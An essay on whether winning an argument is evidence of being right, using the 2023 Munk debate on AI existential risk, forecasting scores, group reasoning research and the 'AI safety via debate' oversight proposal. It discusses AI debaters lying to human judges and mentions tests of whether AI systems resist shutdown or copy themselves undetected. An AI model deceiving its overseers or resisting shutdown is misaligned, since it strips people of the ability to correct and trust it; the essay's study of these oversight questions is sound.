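# Winning an argument and being right: persuasion and accuracy in disputes over machine intelligence

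## What counts as winning an argument and what counts as being right

Researchers, executives and writers have long disagreed about how capable machines will become, how soon, and whether the most capable ones will be dangerous. Their audiences have to decide what to believe years before events could settle the matter, when they can see only who is persuasive. *Rhetorical success* means moving an audience towards one's claim, whether measured by votes, changed opinions, reputation or adopted policy. *Accuracy* means that a claim, or a stated probability, agrees with what happens. A claim can have one without the other, and the more often that happens, the less an audience should infer from a win that the winner is right.

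On June 22, 2023, four researchers in Toronto debated the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, roughly a threat to the survival of humanity. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the Montreal institute Mila argued for it in a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. Credentials did little to distinguish the sides, since Bengio and LeCun had shared a Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for the same body of work.

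The Munk Debates poll the audience before and after, and the side that gains votes wins. Karl von Wendt (2023), who said he sympathised with Bengio and Tegmark, reported in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that 67% voted for the motion and 33% against at the start. When the moderator asked who might change their mind, 92% said they might. The organiser's final count was 64% for and 36% against. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, therefore won, although the audience still rejected their position by a wide margin.

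Accounts differ on the size of the swing. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* and an early version of the organiser's tally, which a reader copied out under von Wendt's post, both gave it as 4%. The results page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives 3%, which matches the published shares. Rounding could explain the difference. A fall from 67.4% to 63.6%, for example, would be 3.8 points, but the rounded shares, 67% and 64%, are only three points apart. The 3% figure is the better one to use because it is the organiser's own.

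The three-point change is a net figure, though, and is easy to misread. Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. But if a tenth of each camp had switched sides, the motion would have lost 6.7 points and gained 3.3, ending at 63.6%, which rounds to the published result. The published shares are therefore consistent with 10% of the audience switching sides as well as with only 3% doing so.

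The vote totals may not even show that anyone changed their mind. The voting system failed, so the organiser collected closing votes by email, and von Wendt could not find out how many people replied. One attendee, commenting on the copy of *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that the voting page would not load and warned against putting much weight on the result. If 670 of 1,000 opening voters supported the motion, nobody changed their mind, and 60% of supporters but 68% of opponents answered the email, the closing count would be 402 to 224, or 64% to 36%. The email count could equally have understated the shift. The recording shows a closing vote of 61% to 39%, and when von Wendt counted the raised hands visible behind the stage, he got something close to a tie.

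*Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* explains that the Soho Forum, a debate series Epstein directs, discards the vote of anyone who does not vote both times. Epstein treats margins under 5% as "really dead heats", and 14 of the forum's first 60 debates ended that way. If a margin means the gap between the two sides' changes, the Munk result is six points (one side up three, the other down three), just above his threshold. But his threshold assumes that the same people voted twice, and nobody can confirm that they did in Toronto.

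### Ways of winning

LeCun and Mitchell won under the usual rule for what organisers call Oxford-style debates. As Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* explains, the winner is the side whose share of the vote rises more between the first and second votes. Close results are common. *Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates* (2016), a study of the American series Intelligence Squared, found that in 30% of its debates the winners' change exceeded the losers' by less than ten points.

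The rule does not obviously favour either side of a motion. Proposers won 60 of the 118 Intelligence Squared debates collected in *Winning on the Merits* (2017). But it may well favour whoever starts behind, because when equal fractions of both camps switch, the larger camp shrinks even if neither side argued better. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2020) after winning a debate himself, pointed out that someone who defends a position with no initial supporters cannot lose. He credited the broader point, that an unpopular starting position is one of the best predictors of victory, to Robin Hanson, who had debated Eliezer Yudkowsky over how suddenly machine intelligence would arrive. Robert Wiblin made the same point about the Munk vote in the Effective Altruism Forum comments, and the calculation above with a tenth of each camp is his, adjusted to the organiser's opening figure.

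There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of 88 Intelligence Squared results, found seven debates in which at least 60% of the audience supported the motion beforehand, and the opponents won six of them. The Munk motion, which started at 67%, would have been in that group. But seven debates is a tiny sample, the cut-off was chosen after looking at the data, and no such pattern appeared when the opponents started far ahead. The finding is a reason to be suspicious of the Munk result, but it is far from proof.

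Intelligence Squared recorded how audience members changed their votes, so the same analysis could also compare each side's persuasion rates. In a 2018 debate on the motion that safe spaces are dangerous, 57% began in favour, 25% against and 18% undecided. The proposers persuaded 44% of their opponents' supporters and 39% of the undecided. The opponents persuaded 26% of the proposers' supporters and 33% of the undecided. The proposers had the higher rate in both comparisons but lost the debate, because their support fell by one point while the other side's rose by ten. They had begun with so many supporters that they lost more people at a modest rate of defection than they gained at a high rate of conversion. Five more of the 88 debates had a similar reversal. Judging which side was more persuasive therefore requires knowing how many people each side could have won over, as well as how many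 it did.

Bengio and Tegmark won comfortably if the winner is the side with the final majority. But that majority mostly reflects what people believed when they walked in, and *Winning a Debate* found that the side ahead at the start was generally ahead at the end. One commenter on the Munk vote remarked that both sides could claim victory, one because most of the audience still agreed with it and the other because it had changed more minds.

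*Reputation* is harder to measure. Mitchell called her opponents' worries ungrounded speculation. Von Wendt thought her manner had probably damaged her standing, while a reader replied that it had helped, since most people take confidence as a good sign, but neither had measured the effect. A debate can also raise the standing of its subject without raising that of any speaker. Another commenter thought the main value of this debate was that it made existential risk from AI a respectable thing to argue about in public.

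An argument can also win by changing *policy*. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter. A letter like that succeeds when laboratories or governments act on it, and they can act without believing that the feared event is likely. In Toronto, Tegmark put the probability of that event above 10%, said he might be wrong, and argued that such a number was high enough to justify caution. An official could accept all of that and still expect things to turn out fine. The adoption of a policy is therefore weak evidence that anyone has come to believe the forecast behind it, and even weaker evidence that the forecast is correct.

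### Ways of being right

The simplest way to be right is to say something true. A claim must be definite enough to be true or false, and the Munk motion is barely definite enough, because "poses an existential threat" specifies no date or probability. According to von Wendt's summary, LeCun compared the danger from AI to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in a hundred million, and Mitchell treated the AI risk as negligible without giving a number. A listener who thought the probability was 2% could honestly have voted either way. Some of the 3-point swing might have come from people who kept their estimate but changed their minds about what "threat" covers.

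Predictions made in passing have the same weakness. One reader credited LeCun with an "audacious concrete prediction" that large language models would soon be obsolete. This is more concrete than the motion, but "soon" gives no date for judging it. To score the prediction, people would need a date and a test for obsolescence, both written down beforehand. The ruling on whether a predicted event happened, under criteria like these, is called its *resolution*. Giving a probability doesn't solve the problem unless everyone knows which event it refers to. Von Wendt first recorded Bengio's view as a 10% to 50% probability of existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected him in the comments, saying that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

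Most honest claims about the future are probabilities, and a single outcome rarely proves a probability right or wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the 70% may still have been right. The remedy is to look at many forecasts together. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. The usual score for a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores are averaged over many questions, and a lower average is better.

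Two forecasters, Ada and Ben, answer the same ten questions, and five of the ten events happen. Ada says 50% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, and each of her forecasts misses by 0.5, so her Brier score is 0.5² = 0.25. Ben says 80% for five of the events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. He is calibrated too. On eight questions he misses by 0.2, which scores 0.04, and on two he misses by 0.8, which scores 0.64. His average is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Ben is the more useful forecaster because his forecasts, unlike Ada's, distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

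Now suppose that Ben has to appear on stage and rounds every forecast to certainty, saying 100% where he believed 80% and 0% where he believed 20%. He is right eight times out of ten, but his Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20 because each of his two misses now adds a full point to the total before averaging. He is also no longer calibrated. If audiences do reward confidence, as the reader who defended Mitchell's manner supposed, the same change has made Ben more persuasive and less accurate.

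It is also possible to *argue well for a claim that proves false*. Someone who bets that a fair die will not land on six has reasoned correctly and will lose one time in six. The reverse happens as well. Mitchell argued, in part, that people have always been afraid of new technology and that earlier hopes of imminent human-level AI had failed. Tegmark pointed to the growing destructive power of weapons, from sticks to bombs. A self-described sceptic about AI doom, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that both appeals to history were legitimate and that both were weak evidence. If advanced AI turns out to be harmless, Mitchell's conclusion will have been true, and the argument from past panics will be about as weak as it was in 2023. (The same goes for Tegmark's weapons if it turns out badly.)

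The reactions to this debate give little reason to think that an audience could set the outcome aside and judge the quality of the arguments. Von Wendt described LeCun and Mitchell as "clearly having far weaker arguments", which astonished a reader of his post, who thought they had made the best points of the night. Both men had watched the same recording, and each preferred the case for what he already believed. There were exceptions, such as the sceptic just mentioned, who rated Bengio the best debater of the four but still disagreed with him.

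### How much a win should move someone

Suppose that a listener knows only that one side won. How far should that shift her opinion? The answer depends on two rates: how often a side wins when its claim is true, and how often it wins when its claim is false. It is easiest to state in *odds*, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{win if right})}{P(\text{win if wrong})}$$

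This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. The prior and posterior odds are the listener's odds before and after she hears the result. The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, how much more probable the win is if the claim is true than if it is false. The difference between the two rates is the *truth advantage*, the extra persuasive success that comes from arguing for the true side.

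Suppose the side with the true claim wins 60% of the time and the side with the false one wins 40%. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A listener who began with even odds, 1 to 1, moves to 1.5 to 1, and her probability that the winner's claim is true rises from 50% to 60%. A listener who began at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, which is a probability of one in seven, or about 14%. Both have responded correctly to the same win, but they still disagree widely. Even with a sizable truth advantage of 20 percentage points, one win leaves an improbable claim far from acceptance.

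A high win rate alone does not make a speaker's wins evidence that she is right. If she wins 90% of her debates whether or not she is right, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her wins should not change anyone's mind. The same reasoning applies to the starting-position effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the opponents of a popular motion win the swing 90% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong. Their win has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so a listener who started at even odds should become only 53% confident that they are right. The proposers would win 20% of the time when they are right and 10% when they are wrong. Their win has a ratio of 2, so it should make the same listener 67% confident that the proposers are right. If something like this was true in Toronto, the opponents' win there was less informative than a win for the proposers would have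 been.

The ratios for repeated wins multiply only to the extent that the wins are independent. Five independent wins at a ratio of 1.5 would raise a listener's probability from 10% to about 46%. But if the same speakers make the same arguments to similar audiences in all five debates, the result is closer to one win counted five times.

### The informed outsider

The *informed outsider*, who can follow the arguments but cannot check the specialist claims they rest on, most needs the two win rates. Most of the Toronto audience presumably fitted that description. An outsider could see that LeCun's case depended on engineers being able to keep advanced AI docile and on nobody being foolish enough to build a version that wasn't, and that Bengio's depended on superhuman AI being possible within perhaps five to twenty years, but could not test either premise between the opening statements and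 the vote. The sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that deciding who was right would have required examining the research on what AI systems can and can't do, which none of the four speakers did, mainly because it would have been too technical for a public debate.

In many fields, outsiders can judge experts by their results without checking their premises. Someone who reads a weather forecast every morning learns by evening whether it was accurate, and within a year has a fair idea of how far to trust the forecaster. Disputes over unprecedented technology provide very little of this feedback, because there are no earlier cases to compare and the claims often cover decades.

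An outsider may learn less than she would expect even from waiting to see what happens. If Tegmark's figure means a 10% chance of catastrophe within some period, and LeCun's means practically zero, then LeCun's view implies a probability of about 100% that the period ends with everyone alive, and Tegmark's implies 90%. If everyone does survive, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1 in LeCun's favour. An outsider who began evenly divided between the two would then lean towards LeCun at only 53%, after waiting out the entire period. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for Tegmark's view, but in the worst case nobody would be left to update on it. And if governments had taken precautions because of the warning, survival might show only that the precautions worked.

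For the same reason, an outsider can't learn from her own experience how often the winners of such debates turn out to be right. She often sees who wins but almost never finds out who was right. To estimate the two rates, she has to use experiments in which the right answer is known, or older disputes that events have since settled, and then judge whether those results apply to these debates.

People who have thought about her position give her five kinds of advice. Some hold that open argument favours the truth, because a false claim is harder to defend against a capable opponent, so a won argument is real evidence for the winner's claim. Others answer that persuasion succeeds for reasons that have little to do with truth, such as confidence, familiarity or a favourable starting position, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A third view is that she should stop scoring the arguments and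 ask which of the speakers deserves trust, given their competence, their interests and their *track record* (their earlier predictions compared with what happened). Philosophers discuss this as the novice's choice between experts. Others maintain that when experts of equal standing disagree, as in Toronto, she has to weigh the arguments herself, including the parts she can only partly check. Finally, some would rather have the disputants bet on their predictions and keep score. The World Economic Forum's *This is how to settle public debates* (2016) argues that a bet forces both parties to agree on well-defined terms, which makes it obvious afterwards who was right.

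## The view that open argument favours the truth

In *Rhetoric*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle defended the study of persuasion, which his teacher Plato had dismissed as a kind of flattery. One of his reasons was that truth has an advantage in argument. He accepted that a trained speaker can argue either side of a question, but wrote that true positions are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". When judges decided wrongly, he therefore blamed the speakers who had the better case and lost. If he was right, winning an argument is evidence for the winner's claim, at least when both sides argue competently.

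Aristotle thought truth's advantage in argument was larger in some settings than in others. Some audiences can't follow an argument from specialist knowledge, so a speaker has to persuade them with notions that everybody already holds. Where certainty is impossible and opinions are divided, he thought listeners rely especially on whether the speaker seems a good person. Disputes about the future of AI fit that description fairly well. He also trusted political assemblies more than juries, because citizens voting on their own vital interests guard against irrelevant appeals, while jurors deciding other people's affairs tend to side with whoever pleases them.

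In 1643 Parliament passed a law requiring a licence for printing. John Milton wanted it to reconsider, as Solomon explains in *History Speaks*, and in *Areopagitica* (1644) he asked, "Who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter?" Most people can think of a true claim that lost an argument. But to oppose censorship, Milton needed only the weaker claim that truth does better when both sides can publish than when an official chooses between them. That can hold even if truth loses many individual arguments.

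In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a true opinion has an advantage because people can rediscover it. He denied that truth always triumphs over persecution, since history is full of cases in which persecutors put it down. They may suppress a true opinion several times, but over the ages someone will usually find it again, until it reappears at a time tolerant enough for it to take hold. Because this can take centuries, it gives little help to someone who has to decide this year whom to believe. Mill did think that argument could help in the short run. He expected the benefit to go to the calmer bystander who hears both sides, and he conceded that free discussion often hardens the opinions of the people arguing.

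People still defend public debate for the sake of the informed outsider who watches it. The Argument's *Who is arguing for?* holds that the two people arguing matter much less than the silent audience, which sees each claim tested against the strongest available counter-argument. The essay responds to the journalist Joe Weisenthal, who had become cynical about debate because chatbots can write a cogent-sounding case for almost anything. It replies that everyone now has the same help with writing, so the arguments themselves will determine the outcome. One reader was unconvinced because he found chatbots much better at smooth prose than at rigour, which he said had made flaws harder for him to spot. If he is right, this is a serious problem, because audiences can reward truth only if someone finds the flaws in falsehoods.

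### Why groups can reason better than their members

Most people prefer arguments for what they already believe, as the reactions to the Toronto debate suggested. Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), thought this bias was part of how argument works, even though it seems to count against the view that open argument favours the truth. They proposed that reasoning evolved mainly for persuading other people and judging their attempts to persuade. Listeners have to be selective, because they would be easy to exploit if they believed everything and would learn very little if they believed nothing. An argument lets a speaker convince someone who does not trust her by showing that the conclusion follows from things the listener already accepts.

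If this is what reasoning is for, people should be lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments. They look for support for their own position and stop when it sounds good enough, since they don't need to improve it until somebody objects. They should be much more demanding when someone else tries to persuade them. Mercier and Sperber found this pattern in earlier experiments. People who had to defend an opinion mostly failed to anticipate objections to it, but when experimenters gave mock jurors a verdict different from their own, nearly all could argue against it. In another experiment, students heard arguments for introducing a compulsory exam. Strong arguments swayed the students it would affect much more than weak ones did, which fits Aristotle's remark about citizens who vote on their own interests.

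When people who disagree argue, they divide the work. Each builds their own case and checks the other's, and neither has to be impartial.

The most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Stafford (2017), reviewing *The Enigma of Reason*, gives a standard version. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 2 and 7. Participants must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side always has an even number on the other.

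The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people miss the 7 and choose the 2, which can't help because the rule allows an even number to have a consonant behind it.

About one person in ten solves the puzzle alone, but groups do far better. *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025) describes an experiment by Moshman and Geil in which 9% of individuals and 75% of groups found the answer. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) cites two other experiments with smaller gains, in which the rate rose from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

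Psychologists usually explain this by *truth wins*, the idea that as soon as one member understands the problem, she can convince the rest. This can explain only part of the 75%. If 9% of people solve the puzzle alone, the chance that a group of five includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. Many of the successful groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start. Mercier and Sperber report that this happens often. One member may see that the 2 is useless and another that the 7 matters, and the group keeps the correct part of each proposal.

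Mercier and Sperber argue that group members don't simply defer to whoever seems cleverest or most confident. They cite transcripts of the discussions, in which most members change their minds only once they are thoroughly convinced that they were wrong. General intelligence is also a poor guide to who has the answer, since its correlation with success on the task is only 0.33. Massolo and colleagues cite an experiment on a different logic problem in which the exchange of arguments explained the groups' advantage better than the members' confidence did. Groups also don't seem to succeed just by trying harder, since paying individuals for correct answers generally doesn't help them.

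The advantage depends on disagreement, though. When everyone in a group already agrees, they give each other new arguments that nobody examines, and they come away more convinced. Something similar may explain a result from Massolo and colleagues, who asked 239 Argentinian students whether short arguments were logically valid. One argument had the premises that no writer is an actress and that some actresses are famous women, and concluded that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could still hold if every writer were a famous woman. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions like this one, students working alone were right 61% of the time and groups only about 50%.

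### When a right minority can win

Whether one person with the right answer can win over a group depends on what psychologists call *demonstrability*, the degree to which a right answer, once somebody proposes it, can be shown to be right to those who disagree. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for it in 1986:

- The group shares a system of concepts and rules, such as arithmetic or logic, that determines what counts as a correct answer.
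- The available information is enough to reach the answer within that system.
- The members who are wrong know the system well enough to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it.
- The member who is right has the ability, the motivation and the time to demonstrate it to them.

The card puzzle meets all four conditions, while matters of taste meet hardly any, and on those the majority usually gets its way. Most questions fall in between. The less demonstrable the answer is, the more group members have to hold it at the start for the group to adopt it.

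Even in logic problems, the correct answer can be harder to demonstrate than it looks. Massolo and Traversi had 24 groups judge eight arguments each and concluded that "truth wins", the rule that a group is right if at least one member is, best described the 192 group answers. It fitted 151 of them, but a rule that required two correct members fitted 148, so there is little evidence that one correct member can persuade a group. When exactly one member had been right beforehand, the group ended up right only 27% of the time. Most of those failures came from an invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

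They then gave other students arguments of the same logical forms but with conclusions for or against abortion. Groups still did better than individuals (77% correct against 67%), but majority rule now described their decisions best. The right answers were as provable as before, so presumably the students found it harder to recognise a proof when they cared about the conclusion. However, 92% of them supported abortion rights, so many groups can't have had much disagreement.

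### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

Three researchers at OpenAI tried to design a procedure that favours the truth. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for AI systems that know more than the people who have to check their answers. Two such systems state answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which one said the most true and useful things. One system's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the premise that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The researchers did not claim to have proved this for human judges, and called it an empirical question whose answer might differ from one setting to another.

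They relied on the opponent's incentives to make the premise true. An adviser who lies to a judge with no opponent present only has to fool someone who knows less than he does. In the game, he also faces an opponent who knows about as much as he does and who wins by exposing him. The opponent needs to show only one flaw. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes a strict version of this rule, in which the judge automatically votes against a debater caught in a lie. A liar therefore has to defend every statement he makes, while his opponent can attack the weakest one. If lies lose for this reason, both sides do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

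When one debater calls a statement false and the other insists that it's true, the judge may not know enough to decide between them. Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to keep narrowing their disagreement until they reached a statement that the judge could check for herself. They illustrated this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She has to state how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to seven, so at least one of them is wrong. Say she claims four from 0 to 7, which is correct, and three from 8 to 15, which is one too many. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice has to split that as well, and Bob again picks a half with a false count. After four splits, she is claiming that a single number, say 15, is prime. Bob wins because the judge can check that 15 is divisible by three.

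Even for a range of a million numbers, the judge would have to check only one, after about 20 splits, instead of counting the primes.

The only formal experiment in the proposal used a computer program as the judge. Two debating programs saw a handwritten digit, and each argued for a different reading of it by choosing pixels to reveal to the judge, which saw nothing else. They couldn't fake pixels. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% if any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. The liar therefore won more than twice as often when it didn't have to commit to a digit.

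This is encouraging, but a pixel is about as easy to check as evidence can be. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised the question of whether the premise holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and experimenters have since tested it with human judges. A public debate also lacks features of the proposed game. Its speakers defend sides fixed beforehand, whereas the programs in the game may both give the same answer. The speakers in Toronto could also lose a point and move on, since nothing obliged them to stay with one disputed statement until the audience could check it. Irving and colleagues warned that the debaters have to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one might tell lies that the other can't refute.

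### A claim about 2040

Suppose two speakers disagree about whether, by the end of 2040, there will be a running AI system that no company or government can shut down. Could the one who is right demonstrate it today?

People arguing about machine intelligence would first need a shared way to decide what counts as a correct answer. Agreeing now on how a referee should rule in 2040 wouldn't tell them how to reason about the question in the meantime. In Toronto, Mitchell and Tegmark both appealed to history, and the audience had no accepted rule for deciding whose history was relevant. People arguing over the four-card logic puzzle may make mistakes in logic, but they usually agree that it applies.

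A lack of *sufficient information* is an even bigger problem. The rule and the four visible faces contain everything needed to solve the card puzzle, but much of what will settle the 2040 question, including research and laws, hasn't happened yet. Irving and colleagues mention the extreme case, a debate about whether a coin landed heads when nobody ever reveals the coin. A speaker can avoid part of this difficulty by claiming only a probability, such as 20%. But then she has to show that the present evidence supports 20% rather than 2%, and she can't check that directly.

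Open argument is more likely to favour the truth when people who are wrong can recognise the right answer once they hear it. In the Wason selection task, someone who wrongly chose the card showing a 2 can see the mistake within a minute by imagining a consonant on the back. Bengio and LeCun know their field as well as almost anyone, yet neither persuaded the other. An informed outsider is even less able to tell which of them is right.

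The person who is right also needs ability, motivation and time. Organisers can give speakers more time by replacing an evening on stage with a written exchange over several months. Motivation is harder to provide, because a speaker who wants votes has little reason to spend that time on technical evidence that most of the audience can't follow.

The 2040 claim meets all four conditions poorly, so it belongs near the end of the scale where majorities win. In public debates, the side that is ahead at the start is usually still ahead at the end, which is at least consistent with this, although a voting audience is not a small group looking for a joint answer.

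Defenders of open argument can reply that nobody has to settle 2040 directly. Long-range claims rest on nearer ones, and people can check many of those, so a dispute about a forecast can be narrowed as in the prime-number game. For example, people can check whether present systems resist being switched off when researchers test them, whether they can copy themselves to other computers without help, and whether their developers can detect it when they do. An opponent has every incentive to expose a speaker who is wrong about such things, and can do so now or within a year or two.

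The reply is good but weaker than the prime number example, because a false total must contain a false half, while a false forecast need not contain a false claim about the present. Two speakers could agree about every test of today's systems and still disagree about what the tests imply for 2040, which is the part of their dispute that nobody can check.

Irving and colleagues pointed out that a dishonest debater can also exploit chance. Where each step of a process is partly random, the debater can choose a path on which every step is plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. A story about 2040 with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. An opponent can't refute any single step, because each is likely. The best remedy they offered was to make debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence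 as well as falsehood. They added that people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that only experiments could show whether such debates work.

The more closely a near claim is connected to a distant one, the more of debate's truth advantage on the first carries over to the second. Suppose present systems are 90% likely to resist shutdown in a good test if the 2040 claim is true, and 50% likely if it is false. Suppose also that debate works very well on the near question, so that the side that says they resist wins 80% of the time when they do and 20% of the time when they don't. If the 2040 claim is true, that side wins with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the claim is false, it wins with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. The truth advantage is 60 percentage points on the near question but only 24 on the distant one. The likelihood ratio is 0.74 / 0.50, or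 about 1.5, so a win for that side would move a listener who gave the 2040 claim a 50% chance to about 60%. She would learn more from a test for which the two views imply opposite results. If systems were only 10% likely to resist when the 2040 claim is false, the ratio would be 0.74 / 0.26, or about 2.8, and the same win would move her to 74%.

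## The view that persuasion succeeds for reasons unrelated to truth

Aristotle's defence of rhetoric was partly an answer to his teacher, Plato. In Plato's *Gorgias*, the rhetoric teacher Gorgias boasts that he has often visited patients with his brother or other doctors and persuaded them to accept medicine or surgery when the doctor couldn't. He also claims that if an orator and a doctor competed before a city's assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get it.

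In Plato's dialogue, Socrates makes Gorgias admit that the orator is more persuasive than the doctor only in front of a crowd that knows no medicine, since he wouldn't convince other doctors. So to an audience without knowledge, a speaker who lacks it is more convincing than one who has it. Socrates says the orator needs only "some device of persuasion" that makes him seem to know better than the experts. An informed outsider is in the same position as that crowd on every point she can't check.

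Gorgias used the same skill to persuade patients to accept treatment they presumably needed that his orator uses to persuade the assembly to appoint a physician who knows no medicine. On this view, the things that win arguments are about as available to a speaker who is wrong as to one who is right. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and a listener learns almost nothing from a win. This differs from the claim that persuasive people are usually wrong, which would mean a listener could do well by believing whoever lost.

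Plato offered no evidence that assemblies behave like this, and he was not neutral about orators. Psychologists have since studied several candidates for his "device".

### Confidence

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to assess two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One adviser was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities and was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Two of the experiments also showed that the advisers' confidence affected how much the students thought the advisers knew. Psychologists call this the *confidence heuristic*.

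Ben faced a similar choice when he rounded his forecasts to certainty for the stage. Rounding made them less accurate, but on this evidence it would probably have improved his standing. Anyone who argues about AI faces the same temptation. A speaker who is certain that AI will kill everyone, or certain that it won't, can sound better informed than one who puts the chance at 15%.

It is reasonable to rely on confidence as long as not too many speakers fake it, because people are often surer of things they know well. Listeners also stop relying on it when they have a reason to. Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that a mistake hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment with two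 witnesses to a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible, but they favored the unconfident one after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments that people assume confidence is a good sign until they learn how well a particular person's confidence matches her accuracy, and then judge her by that match instead. According to *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults make this correction but children of five and six don't.

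The correction requires a mistake that the audience can see, and the participants in these experiments learned of one almost at once. But someone who is certain about what will happen in 2040 can get the benefit of the doubt for many years, unless he also makes a confident claim that people can check next month and it proves wrong. His opponents have good reason to look for such mistakes, even on side issues, since the witnesses' error in the experiments was not about the accident itself.

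Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, although the difference disappears when the situation is highly certain. This tendency helps reflective listeners when a speaker blusters, but it helps less once speakers know about it, because anyone can say "I might be wrong" before making an unsupported claim.

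### Detailed stories

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 Canadian undergraduates. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

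That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The rule is that two things together are never more probable than either one alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the *conjunction fallacy*. The students seem to have judged how well each description resembled Linda, and adding feminism improved the resemblance.

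The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who wasn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the first option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Of 75 new students, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Another 58 students read an argument for each answer. The correct argument was that some bank tellers aren't feminists and Linda could be one of them. The bad argument was only that she resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. Of these students, 65% found the bad argument more convincing, which is evidence against the idea that people recognise the right answer as soon as they hear it.

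Expert knowledge of the subject did not help. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians lists of symptoms for several patients. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Most physicians ranked the two symptoms together as more probable than the paralysis alone. Across five such problems, they made this error 91% of the time on average. Training in statistics helped more, at least when the question made the relation between the two options easy to see. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% got the Linda problem wrong.

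Critics reply that much of this comes from the wording, since "probable" can mean something like "plausible" in everyday speech. People make far fewer mistakes when asked about numbers of people instead of probabilities, an effect Tversky and Kahneman themselves first described. When the researchers confronted 24 physicians with their errors, none defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. This result is more encouraging for defenders of debate, since it shows that the mistake has high demonstrability, at least among physicians, once somebody points it out.

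People make the same mistake with forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment in which one group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland *and* relations were to break off. The second group gave the higher probability. The invasion makes the story better because it gives a reason for the break, but it also makes the story less likely. Yudkowsky advised readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. In *Burdensome Details*, he interrupts a story about China and an arms race to ask how the storyteller knows it will be China.

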